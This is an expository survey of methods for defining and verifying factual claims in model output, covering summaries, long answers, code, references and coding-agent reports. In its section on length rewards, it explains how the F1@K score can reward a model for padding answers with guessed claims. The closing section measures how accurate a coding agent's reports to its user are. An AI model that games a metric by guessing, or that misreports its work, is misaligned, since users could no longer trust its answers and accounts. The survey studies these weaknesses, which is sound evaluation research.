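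The verdict also depends on what researchers treat as the source. In XSum, one of the news datasets in RoSE, the reference summary is the article's first sentence, and the rest of the article serves as the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, noticed that details such as first names often appeared only in that first sentence. A summary could give a person's correct name and still count as unsupported, so they added the sentence back to the source before checking the summaries.

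### Sentences, questions and atomic claims

The simplest unit for checking whether a summary is faithful to its source is the whole sentence. Kryściński and colleagues trained a model, FactCC, to compare each summary sentence with the full source document, because a summary sentence often combines several passages and a single source sentence may contain a pronoun that makes sense only in context. For training data, they took sentences from news articles and either paraphrased them or introduced an error, for example by swapping a name or number or adding "not". FactCC reached 74% accuracy on real summaries, with faithful and unfaithful sentences weighted equally. A similar model trained on the short, standalone claims in FEVER reached 52%, barely better than guessing.

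A verdict on a whole sentence does not show which part is wrong. One article in the FactCC study reported that Nyia Parler, 41, could not yet be extradited to face charges after her quadriplegic son was left in the woods for days. A model's summary described Parler as the quadriplegic man left in the woods. A second version of FactCC also marks the words it identifies as wrong. *Faithful by Design* (2026) still uses whole sentences, scoring 1,800 summaries of clinical trials by the share of sentences that the trial record entails.

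Wang and colleagues' method, QAGS, instead picks out names and noun phrases in a summary and generates questions that have them as answers. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average overlap between the two answers. In their example, a summary of a rugby report says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, while the report credits Joel Moon. The second model therefore gives two different answers to "Who scored their first try of the season?", and the overlap is zero.

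This locates an error more precisely than checking whole sentences does, but it checks only the answer, not the rest of the question. Another question in the example asks how many matches the team won. Both texts give the answer "six matches", which counts as full agreement, although both describe an unbeaten run, which could include draws. The method would probably also miss many errors in words that are not names or noun phrases, such as a dropped "may".

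Even so, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on one news dataset, though only 0.17 on XSum. On the first dataset, the best of the older measures, which count shared words or compare texts by their similarity, reached 0.30. Questions can also test whether a summary includes what is in the source. According to *TRUE* (2022), a related method, QuestEval, also generates questions from the source and looks for the answers in the summary.

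Many recent evaluations instead prompt a model to split the summary into atomic claims. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) defines an atomic claim as the smallest complete statement that someone can judge true or false, and tells the model to split off descriptive phrases that state a separate fact. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), which deals with summaries of conversations, forbids the model to use the original conversation when it extracts claims. This reduces the risk that the model will silently correct errors in the summary. *MaxIM* (2026) uses one prompt for both summaries and pieces of the source, so the wording of a definition alone does not determine which of the two tests the claims are used for.

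Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the causal links between them. The prompt in *LOOMSUM* (2026), which is written for summaries of documents with tables, therefore keeps a number and its interpretation together if the summary explicitly connects them. For example, "Sales fell 8% because a factory closed" stays one claim, and it fails verification if the source gives a strike as the cause.

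The argument for splitting sentences into smaller claims is that people overlook small errors in text that is mostly right. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this on about 10,000 summary sentences, from two datasets, that human annotators had labelled as faithful or not. It used the prompt from *FActScore* to split each sentence into about five claims, and had five models check every claim against the source. Under the strict rule that one unsupported claim makes a sentence unfaithful, the human labels should follow the worst verdict in each sentence. For all five models and both datasets, they followed the average verdict more closely.

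That pattern could also come from mistakes by the models, since one wrong verdict changes the minimum more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at sentences that the annotators had labeled faithful but where all five models rejected at least one claim. These made up 13.9% of the faithful sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. They inspected ten from each dataset and confirmed an error in four and five of them, respectively. If those small samples are typical, roughly one "faithful" sentence in twenty contains an error that all five models detected and the annotators missed.

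One of the confirmed errors was a wrong digit in a council resolution's number. In another, the summary said that a city would provide land for housing, but the source reported only a recommendation to approve the terms. In a third, the summary called a genetic disorder "rare", but the source did not. An annotator judging the whole sentence could easily pass it, because the rest was accurate and the disorder may well be rare. As a separate claim, "The disorder is rare" has no support in the source.

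## What counts as a claim in a long answer to a question?

Unlike a summary, a long answer to an open question usually has no source document to check it against, so the checker has to search for evidence. Each claim therefore needs enough detail for the search to find the right page. Answers also mix facts with advice, comparisons and speculation. Since 2023, researchers have revised the definition of a claim several times, mostly to deal with these two difficulties.

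### One piece of information at a time

Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, much like a content unit in the Pyramid method. They tested the definition by asking three models to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia covers people well and rarely contradicts itself, and biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, so they could use a definition with no rule about opinions, vague statements or advice.

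InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each sentence into claims separately, and human annotators corrected the result. One sentence about Ylona Garcia, which names three television programmes, became eight claims. Wikipedia supported four of them, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show", but not the two claims that she appeared in the other programmes. The annotators labelled the last two claims, that those programmes are TV shows, irrelevant because a biography has no reason to describe programmes its subject never appeared in. The published scores include irrelevant claims in the total, so each of the two errors counts twice. The sentence would score 4/8, compared with 4/6 without the irrelevant claims.

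Several of these claims begin with "She". That is harmless here, because the checker looks only at the Wikipedia article about Garcia.

The lack of a rule about opinions causes problems even in biographies. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, a system that searches the web before it answers, and classed five as subjective. One was a prediction that an actor's achievements would "surely prove to be as heroic" as his characters. Perplexity AI had copied a journalist's opinion, which is quoted in Wikipedia, and the evaluation counted it as a factual error.

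### Making claims searchable

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which extends the approach to 38 topics. SAFE uses Google Search instead of a single Wikipedia article, so the claims have to name their subjects.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes SAFE's extraction as three steps. A model first splits the answer into claims with the *FActScore* prompt, to which SAFE adds only a brief task description. It then rewrites each claim to replace vague references. Finally, it decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. Wei and colleagues illustrate this last step with an answer about the Eiffel Tower that also says the Nile is in Egypt. That claim is true but irrelevant, so it should not earn the model any credit.

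Song and colleagues, whose own method competes with SAFE, object that SAFE's relevance check discards good claims. In five texts it removed 11% of 211 claims, and they judged 58% of the removed claims, only about 13, to be relevant. Some of these judgements are debatable. One removed claim gave the construction dates of a Sicilian castle. The question asked how castles looked when fully furnished and also asked for especially beautiful castles, so the castle is relevant, but its dates arguably are not. The other removed claims were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or were not claims at all, so removing them corrected mistakes made in SAFE's first step.

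Neither of SAFE's additions tests whether evidence could settle a claim. In an example from Song and colleagues, a simple explanation of why beetroot is red compares the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. SAFE extracts six claims from it, including "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" and one that calls the pigment a "special helper". If the checker rejects both, these two figures of speech limit the answer's score to 4/6.

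### Only what evidence could settle

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, extracts only verifiable claims. Each must describe "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". An event is a change, such as Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA in California in 1993, and a state is a condition that holds, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. The modifiers are details, such as a time or place, that readers need to identify the event or thing the claim is about. It must also be possible to confirm or refute the claim using a reliable source such as Wikipedia. The definition excludes personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, advice and instructions.

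In one of the prompt's worked examples, a writer quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and speculates that NBA history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The only claim extracted is that Garnett said the quoted words. In another, a sentence about the sweet potato's "large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots" becomes five claims, one for each of the four descriptions and one for the use of the roots as a vegetable. The adjectives evidently do not count as necessary modifiers, because a reader knows which roots are meant without them. The rule seems to be that details which identify something stay in the claim, while details which add a new fact become separate claims. The prompt doesn't state this rule, so the model has to infer it.

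VeriScore also resolves references during extraction, using a sliding window. For each sentence of the answer, the program gives the model the question, up to three preceding sentences, the sentence itself between two markers, and the following sentence, if there is one. The model extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to fill in names, times and places. When the text is not an answer to a question, the program supplies the first sentence of the paragraph in place of the question, but only if the paragraph has more than five sentences.

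In the Eiffel Tower answer, for example, the second window marks the sentence "It rises to about 330 metres and has four levels open to visitors." The preceding sentence shows what "It" refers to, so the model can write "The Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres tall" without SAFE's separate rewriting step. For the remark about beauty, the model should return "No verifiable claim." However, the model has to run once per sentence, which is slow, and it cannot recover a name that appears only four or more sentences earlier.

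Three annotators compared the two methods' claims from 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit anecdotes and short stories. They preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgements, and only slightly in 19 of those. All three agreed on 99 of the texts (Fleiss' kappa was 0.77). They complained that SAFE had extracted personal anecdotes ("My grandpa assembled a TV") and trivia ("3.2 is a number"). It had also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Even if the last two claims are unsupported, the two trivial ones raise precision to 1/2.

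The comparison probably exaggerates VeriScore's advantage. To save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, which might have removed the claim "3.2 is a number". They also told the annotators to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce. But the annotators preferred VeriScore for biographies too, where there is little unverifiable content to remove, so its filter cannot explain the whole difference.

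Song and colleagues also counted how many verifiable claims VeriScore found per sentence in GPT-4's responses. It found 0.03 in stories, 0.92 in responses to everyday chatbot requests, 1.71 in explanations for laypeople, 2.08 in biographies and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Min and colleagues had counted 4.4 atomic facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies. The texts came from different models, but a gap this large suggests that each VeriScore claim contains considerably more information than an atomic fact. The low figure for stories shows that the filter removes nearly all fiction. Some unverifiable claims still get through, since only 71% of those extracted from GPT-4o's stories could in principle be verified. The ratios also don't measure how many verifiable claims the extractor missed.

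### Rewarding an answer for its length

A model can reach perfect precision by making one safe statement. SAFE therefore uses a score called F1@K, which VeriScore adopts, to reward answers for the number of supported claims as well as the share. For a response *y* with the list of claims *A<sub>y</sub>*, let *S* be the number of claims that the evidence supports. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{|A_y|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

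and the score is 0 if *S* is 0. *P* is the factual precision. *R<sub>K</sub>*, the recall, rises with each supported claim until there are *K* of them. VeriScore sets *K* separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims in the responses of all the models tested. This gave 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday requests. A model's VeriScore on a task is the average of F1@K over its responses.

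Suppose one answer makes five claims, all supported, and another makes 16, of which 12 are supported.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Long | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With *K* = 10 the long answer wins, despite its four unsupported claims. With *K* = 5 the short one wins.

The formula can also reward guessing. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, it simplifies to 2*S*/(|*A<sub>y</sub>*| + *K*). So if an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 0.67 with *K* = 10, so it would gain on average from any guess with a better than one-in-three chance of being supported. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, only precision affects the score.

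This happened to a mild degree when Song and colleagues tested models on questions that need only short answers, with *K* = 4. The evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's. But GPT-4o made 3.4 claims per response and Haiku made 5.5, so Haiku got the higher score. Song and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether longer answers should score higher, especially since Min and colleagues found that models make more errors later in a biography.

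The choice of *K* can also change a score a lot. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of factual errors in model output, reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on SAFE's own test questions with *K* = 64 but 66.4 with *K* = 178.

Recall in this sense depends only on the number of supported claims, so any *K* of them give full recall. The key facts used to evaluate summaries, by contrast, specify what a good text should include. Song and colleagues acknowledge that VeriScore does not check whether a claim is on topic. Without SAFE's relevance check, the remark about the Nile would count towards *K*.

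Their results support testing models on more than biographies. They ranked 16 models on each of six tasks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings for biographies and everyday requests had a tau of only 0.39.

### Claims that cannot be split

As with the minister's resignation, some statements lose their meaning when an extractor splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Andrew Johnson, the first US president to be impeached. According to the sentence, his impeachment set a precedent for reserving the procedure for "clear cases of serious misconduct rather than political disagreements". An extractor that insists on one piece of information per claim might return these three:

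- Andrew Johnson was impeached.
- Johnson's impeachment set a precedent.
- Impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct.

The claim that Johnson was impeached is true but was never in doubt. The claim about a precedent leaves out what the precedent was, and the claim about misconduct has become an opinion on how impeachment ought to work. A checker that accepts the opinion could pass all three claims even if Johnson's case had no influence on later ones. VeriScore would therefore keep the sentence whole.

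However, the definition does not always settle how far to divide a statement. Another example from Song and colleagues is the statement that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. They are unsure whether this is a single state or an event and two states, and they call their definition a working one.

Keeping such statements whole makes them harder to check. In samples of 200, claims from *FActScore*'s biographies averaged 7 words, while VeriScore's claims from explanations for laypeople averaged 12. When annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with Google results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Often the results confirmed parts of a claim but not the connection between them. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search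 result mentioned both the tigers and the period.

Song and colleagues searched further by hand for evidence on 15 of the inconclusive claims, but confirmed only one and weakly contradicted another. VeriScore nevertheless counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score on complex answers may partly reflect the limits of search snippets.

### The least context that identifies the subject

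Replacing a pronoun with a name is not enough if several people share the name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which states that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the extractor writes only "Ann Jansson", a page about another Ann Jansson could support the claim. If it adds her date of birth and her club, the checker must also confirm those, and many pages about the right person will not mention them.

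Gunjal and Durrett call a claim molecular if it meets two criteria. The first, decontextuality, requires the claim to mean the same on its own as it did in the response. The second, minimality, is a rule for choosing among the rewrites that satisfy the first. If *M* is the set of these rewrites and *E*(*m*) the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*, the best choice is

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

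The extractor should add the detail that the most sources are likely to mention. For example, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version with her date of birth, and "rugby player" is a better description of Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys".

Nobody can count every supporting document, so Gunjal and Durrett approximate the rule with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model identifies the claim's subject, uses only its training to judge whether others share the name, and picks a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or location. In the second, it adds that detail to the claim, using the response as context. The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous, and it will miss a namesake that wasn't in the model's training data.

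They tested it on 726 claims from biographies of people with common names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and the support came from the right person's page. The table compares the original atomic claims with versions that add context in three different ways. The last column comes from a separate inspection of 25 claims.

| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct overall | Correct on unsupported claims | Judged minimal |
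|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, as in *FActScore* | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | not assessed |
| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% |

Every form of added context helped, which is good evidence that atomic claims can be too small. The case for the molecular version is weaker. It was best at rejecting unsupported claims but still accepted most of them. The simple prompt was more accurate overall, and the molecular version's advantage in minimality is based on 25 claims.

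Adding too much context can make a supported claim fail verification. Gunjal and Durrett measured this in a separate experiment on 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. One claim was that an album came out in 2018. The rewritten version correctly named the album but also called it a compilation. The researchers then generated articles that confirmed the original claim without mentioning the extra detail, and counted how often the rewritten claim failed. After checking the cases by hand, they estimated that such harmful additions affected 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. A biography contains dozens of claims, so at the higher rate several could fail because of details that the extractor added.

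### Back to whole sentences

Balancing size and context is still an open problem. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, is one attempt to solve it, and two papers from 2026 take nearly opposite approaches.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a whole sentence copied word for word from a deep research report, which an AI agent writes after searching and combining many sources. The judge sees the full report as context. They keep sentences whole because extracting smaller claims introduces errors, and because a benchmark made of whole sentences will work with whatever checking methods come later. Keeping the context outside the claim requires a capable judge, since Niwa and colleagues found that several models became much less accurate when they saw the whole response.

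The judge still has to consider the parts of each sentence. If a reliable source contradicts any part, and no equally strong source supports that part, the sentence counts as contradictory. If nothing contradicts the sentence but some part remains unresolved, it is inconclusive. It counts as supported only if every part is supported. Because the judge splits the sentence in its reasoning, nobody can inspect the list of parts, and the verdict alone does not show which part failed.

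Even specialists had trouble judging whole sentences. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check reports on their own research topics and hid 143 test sentences with known answers among the rest. The students judged only 60.8% of these correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the test sentences, and most of the students' mistakes were failures to notice them. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that annotators overlook small mistakes in otherwise accurate summary sentences.

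Huang and colleagues then let AI agents challenge the students' verdicts by submitting evidence, and the students decided whether to change their labels. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. The researchers used the revised labels to test automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. Their own agent, DeepFact-Eval, was right about 83.4% of sentences, compared with 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for VeriScore.

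This gap does not show that whole sentences are the better unit. Huang and colleagues attribute it mainly to evidence, because SAFE and VeriScore read short search snippets while DeepFact-Eval reads documents and asks follow-up questions about them. The scoring may also have widened the gap, because SAFE and VeriScore judge each small claim separately and the researchers marked a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed. If a checker recognises 80% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence with five claims passes only 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). VeriScore actually accepted 37% of the supported sentences.

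### A core statement with qualifiers

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) keep the context but score it separately. They object that VeriScore rejects a whole claim when one modifier is wrong. Their example is a statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore extracts this as one claim, so a wrong year would reduce the claim's score to zero even if the population figure were right.

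TriQua represents a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, is located in, Europe). For a more complex fact, it adds qualifiers to the triple. The population example becomes (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. Qualifiers may modify only the triple, not each other, and a general property of the subject or object should normally become a separate fact.

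The checker looks up and judges the fact as a whole, then marks any part that is wrong. The triple counts as one unit, as does each qualifier, and the score is the share of distinct units that the evidence supports. If only the year is wrong, the population statement scores 2/3. Counting distinct units keeps repeated context from distorting the score. For example, if a sentence names two trophies that Ronaldo won with Corinthians, the club may be a qualifier in both facts, but it counts once.

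Partial credit makes sense only when the core statement can stand without its qualifier. The earlier claim was that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. If the checker marked only the condition as wrong, the answer could still get credit for an unconditional forecast that it doesn't contain.

In their main test, Liu and colleagues scored 157 of ChatGPT's biographies and compared the results with the shares of supported facts that human annotators had found for *FActScore*. With the largest Qwen model they used, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, an earlier method that uses triples without qualifiers. TriQua also had the smallest error with each of the other four models. The differences between the methods are small, and the human scores count atomic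 facts, which favours a method with small units. In a more direct test of the idea, TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points when each triple and its qualifiers counted as a single claim.

Qualifiers were more useful for complicated text. On answers to SAFE's test questions, which cover abstract subjects as well as people, a model classified 98.5% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the original text, compared with 92.9% of RefChecker's.

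For short claims, not splitting worked best. Liu and colleagues gave models a claim with its evidence and had them judge it either directly or through its parts. On F1, which here combines precision and recall for the verdicts, direct judgement scored 86.2 with the largest Qwen model, against 85.9 for splitting with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. With a smaller model, direct judgement led TriQua by about four points, mainly because TriQua rejected too many supported claims, since one failed part was enough to reject the whole. The models in this test already had the evidence they needed, and smaller claims might still help a checker find better pages when it has to search.

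## What counts as a claim in code and in a list of references?

In a summary or a long answer, a claim is a sentence or part of one. A line of code such as `return a + b` is neither true nor false, but it is correct if the user wants a function that adds two numbers. A bibliography entry is not a sentence, but it implies that a particular paper exists and that the people listed wrote it. Researchers have to decide what claims code and references imply before they can check them, and different definitions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same output.

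### A whole snippet as one claim

Chern and colleagues treat a whole code snippet as one claim, which is true if the code runs correctly and does what the user asked. A function that sorts a list from smallest to largest is therefore a false claim if the user asked for the opposite order.

No web page will say whether a newly written function works, so the evidence has to come from running it. The check uses a model (ChatGPT or GPT-4) and a Python interpreter:

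1. The model reads the user's request and writes three test inputs.
2. It also writes three solutions of its own to the same request.
3. The interpreter runs each solution on each input. For each input, the majority output becomes the expected output.
4. The interpreter runs the original snippet on the same inputs. The claim counts as true only if every output matches the expected one.

One test problem is to count how many times the digit 7 appears in the numbers below *n* that are divisible by 11 or 13. ChatGPT's function counted how many of those numbers contain a 7. Below 100, these are 77 and 78, so it returned 2. The right answer is 3, because 77 contains two sevens. The table shows what happened when each model ran the check.

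| Model running the check | Input *n* | Outputs of its three solutions | Expected output | Output of the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | 150 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | 200 | 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 |

With GPT-4, the check rejected the snippet. Two of ChatGPT's three solutions repeated the snippet's mistake and outvoted the correct one, so the check accepted faulty code.

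Chern and colleagues had ChatGPT solve the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and used the tests that come with them to decide which solutions were right. With GPT-4, their check reached an F1 of 92.11, compared with 85.26 when GPT-4 was shown three worked examples and looked for errors in the code without running it. F1 combines the share of accepted programs that work with the share of working programs that the check accepts.

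These F1 figures make the two methods look closer than they are. About two thirds of the programs worked, so a check that accepted everything would have an F1 of about 80. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that running the tests caught 41 of 53 faulty programs, while GPT-4 caught 20 by reading the code. With ChatGPT, running the tests caught 29 and reading the code caught 2.

Chern and colleagues describe two main types of failure, one of which is that the test inputs may be too similar. For a problem that asks for the number of vowels in a word, ChatGPT's function ignored capital letters. GPT-4's solutions handled capitals properly, but its three test words ("encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful") contained no capitals, so all the outputs matched.

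The candidate solutions may also be wrong. Another problem asks for code that writes a number in binary with "db" at each end, so 0 should become "db0db". GPT-4 did include 0 among its test inputs, but all three of its solutions returned "dbdb", as did the faulty snippet. A majority vote removes errors only when the solutions fail in different ways, and solutions from the same model may well share a mistake.

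A verdict on a whole snippet, like one on a whole sentence, does not show which part is wrong. Each response in this experiment was a single function, so the claim-level and response-level scores are identical.

### An imported package as one claim

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) checks a much smaller part of a program, the imports. Python programs often begin by importing packages, which are collections of ready-made code. Each import implies that a package with that name exists, but models sometimes invent names. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name for users to install.

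A pattern search finds every import statement, so extraction needs no language model. A program then looks up each imported name in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue of Python packages. If the name isn't there, the program checks the list of modules that come with Python. A name that appears in neither place is counted as a hallucination.

Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,085 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. GPT-4's programs contained 1,348 imports, and the lookup failed for 82 of them, or 6%. Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, had no failures, but it imported only 29 packages and rarely wrote a useful program. The two models tied at 0.96 on the benchmark's overall score for this task, which rewards responding and avoiding hallucinations. An answer with no imports contains no claims under this definition, so it cannot contain an error.

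The two definitions can disagree in both directions. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and a model writes:

```python
import statistics

def middle(values):
    return statistics.mean(values)
```

The `statistics` module comes with Python, so the import is correct. But the function returns the mean. For the numbers 1, 2 and 9 it gives 4, while the median is 2, so the snippet is false as a claim. (The test inputs matter here too, since the mean and median of 1, 2 and 3 are the same.)

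Now suppose the user wants a function that tells whether a web server's status code means "page not found":

```python
from rest_framework import status

def is_missing(code):
    return code == status.HTTP_404_NOT_FOUND
```

This function works when the package is installed, so it should pass the test by Chern and colleagues. But it fails the lookup because it imports the package as `rest_framework`, while PyPI lists it as `djangorestframework`. This mismatch occurred in the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. Their examples of hallucinated packages include `rest_framework` for two Llama models and, for GPT-4, `win32com`, which users install as part of `pywin32`.

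They found such mismatches when they searched for the hallucinated names in large collections of web text used to train models. For Llama 3 70B, 21 of 29 names appeared there. Some were real packages listed in the index under a different name. Others were outdated packages, files within someone's own project, or functions inside another package. The examples also include obvious placeholders such as `your_module`. The 6% for GPT-4 is therefore the share of imports whose names are missing from the index, and the share of invented packages must be lower.

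A correct import is also little evidence that the rest of the program works. For example, the lookup doesn't detect calls to functions that the package doesn't have. It finds one dangerous kind of error with little effort, but it cannot replace running the code.

### The parts of a reference

For references, Chern and colleagues treat a paper's title, year and authors together as one claim. A model extracts these from a literature review, and a program searches for the title on Google Scholar, assuming that the first result will be the paper if it exists. The title and year must match exactly, apart from capital letters. For the authors, a model checks whether every surname in the reference appears in the retrieved list, so "Smith et al." is acceptable. The claim counts as false if any of the three parts fails its check.

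ChatGPT's reviews contained 186 references, of which only 33 were correct. With GPT-4, the check accepted 30 of the correct references and none of the false ones, for a claim-level F1 of 95.24. When GPT-4 judged the references from memory, it accepted 29 correct ones and about 96 false ones, for an F1 of 36.71. The gap is much larger than for code, probably because a model can work through a short function by reading it but cannot tell from a plausible title whether the paper exists.

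In all three mistakes, the check rejected a correct reference. In one case, it rejected the real title of a long paper on MDMA-assisted psychotherapy. Chern and colleagues blame abbreviations for such mismatches. In another, it rejected the correct author list for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Exact matching of years could cause similar errors when a paper appears online one year and in a journal the next.

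Ravichander and colleagues check only the title of each reference. A model extracts the titles from the response, and a program looks for each one in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. A reference with a real title and invented authors therefore passes. Chern and colleagues report a likely example, a reference to "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment" by Acemoglu and Restrepo, dated 2019. Their check found the title but rejected the authors and the year. The title-only check would accept this reference if Semantic Scholar lists the title.

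| Reference | Title, year and authors | Title only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in every part | True | True |
| Real title, invented authors | False | True |
| Real title and authors, wrong year | False | True |
| Invented title, real authors | False | False |
| Real paper that doesn't support the statement it is cited for | True | True |

The better definition depends on the use. A reader who wants to find the paper usually needs only the title. A researcher who copies the reference into an article also needs the correct authors and year. Treating the title, authors and year as three separate claims would serve both. The check by Chern and colleagues already records which part failed, but its final verdict does not distinguish a wrong year from an invented paper.

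Neither definition covers whether the cited paper supports the statement beside it, which both groups of researchers leave to future work. The omission is serious in the test by Ravichander and colleagues, because its prompts ask for references that support false statements, such as "Shaking hands cannot spread coronavirus." A real but irrelevant paper passes the title check and makes the false statement look better supported. Ravichander and colleagues do, however, reward models for declining to provide references.

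The choice of index also matters. One of their examples of a hallucinated answer to the coronavirus prompt cites web pages from the World Health Organization and other health bodies. An index of research papers would not normally list such pages, even if they exist.

### Nine tasks with different units

Imports and references are two of the nine tasks in HALOGEN, which has 10,923 prompts. Each task has its own prompts, procedure for splitting responses into units, and method for checking those units.

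| Task | Unit | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Python program | An imported package | PyPI and Python's own modules |
| Find references for a false statement | A title | Semantic Scholar |
| Summarise a news article | An atomic fact | A model compares it with the article |
| Simplify a text | An atomic fact | A model compares it with the original |
| Write a biography | An atomic fact | The method from *FActScore* |
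| Answer yes or no and justify the answer | The answer and each item in the justification | Known answers |
| Count the items that meet a condition, then list them | The number and each item | A list of valid items |
| Describe a meeting between two people who could not have met | The whole response | A model judges whether it confirms the meeting |
| List more items than exist | Each item | A list of valid items |

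The definitions are far less detailed than those in the prompts for long answers. For summaries, the model gets a one-sentence instruction to break the passage into "independent facts". This may be enough when the checker has the source text. On 100 such facts, the researchers agreed with the model's verdict 91% of the time.

The main score is the average share of unsupported units per response, excluding responses where the model declined to answer. Among the tasks where a model should respond, GPT-4's score ranged from 3% for summaries to 86% for yes-or-no questions. These percentages are hard to compare because the share of units that one mistake makes wrong depends on the task. In one set of yes-or-no questions, the model must say whether a number is prime, and every number in the set is prime. A correct "yes" is one correct unit. A model that answers "no" and lists factors gets every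 unit wrong, so one mistake gives the response a score of 100%.

Another set lists one-way flights between cities and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another. GPT-4 wrongly answered that there was a route from E to K through F, M and J. The flights from E to F and from F to M were in the list, but the other two were not. Three of the five claims were wrong (the answer and two flights), which gives a score of 60%. A shorter route that used only invented flights would have scored 100%, although its answer to the question would have been no more wrong.

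Comparing models within a task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues found that no single task predicted the ranking of models on the others well, and Song and colleagues found different rankings for biographies and everyday requests. These results support testing several tasks, but they don't show whether the rankings differ because the models have different abilities or because the tasks use different units to count errors.

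### Statements about code

Coding agents write and run code over many steps and report to the user in ordinary language. An agent might say that all tests passed, that a crash came from a particular function, or that changing a setting would prevent it. The evidence for these claims is in the code, its history and what happened afterwards, and an encyclopedia or a web search will rarely help to check them.

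In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) checked such statements using the complete record of one software project. Claude models wrote all 21,000 lines of the program, a tool for recovering data formats from Apple software, and Leith kept the session transcripts. A model split the agent's 678 responses into 9,967 components. Leith analysed the 6,818 from concluding paragraphs, bold text or summary tables, since users are likely to pay most attention to these.

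The definition sorts the components by the kind of evidence that could confirm or refute them. Two models from competing companies, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex), independently assigned the categories and verdicts. They agreed well on the categories (Cohen's kappa of 0.80).

| Category | Example | What settles it | Accurate, judged by Claude | Accurate, judged by Codex |
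|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | How many tests passed | The code at the time of the response | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Mechanism | How existing code handles a certain input | The code at the time of the response | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Root cause | Why a scan returned wrong results | Whether a fix aimed at that cause later worked | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Proposed fix | A change that should solve the problem | Whether the project adopted the change and it worked | 79.4% | 79.8% |

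A fifth category, which receives no verdict, covers intentions, questions, opinions and hedges, such as a remark that the cause is still unknown. About two thirds of the components were single facts, and about one in six was a proposed fix.

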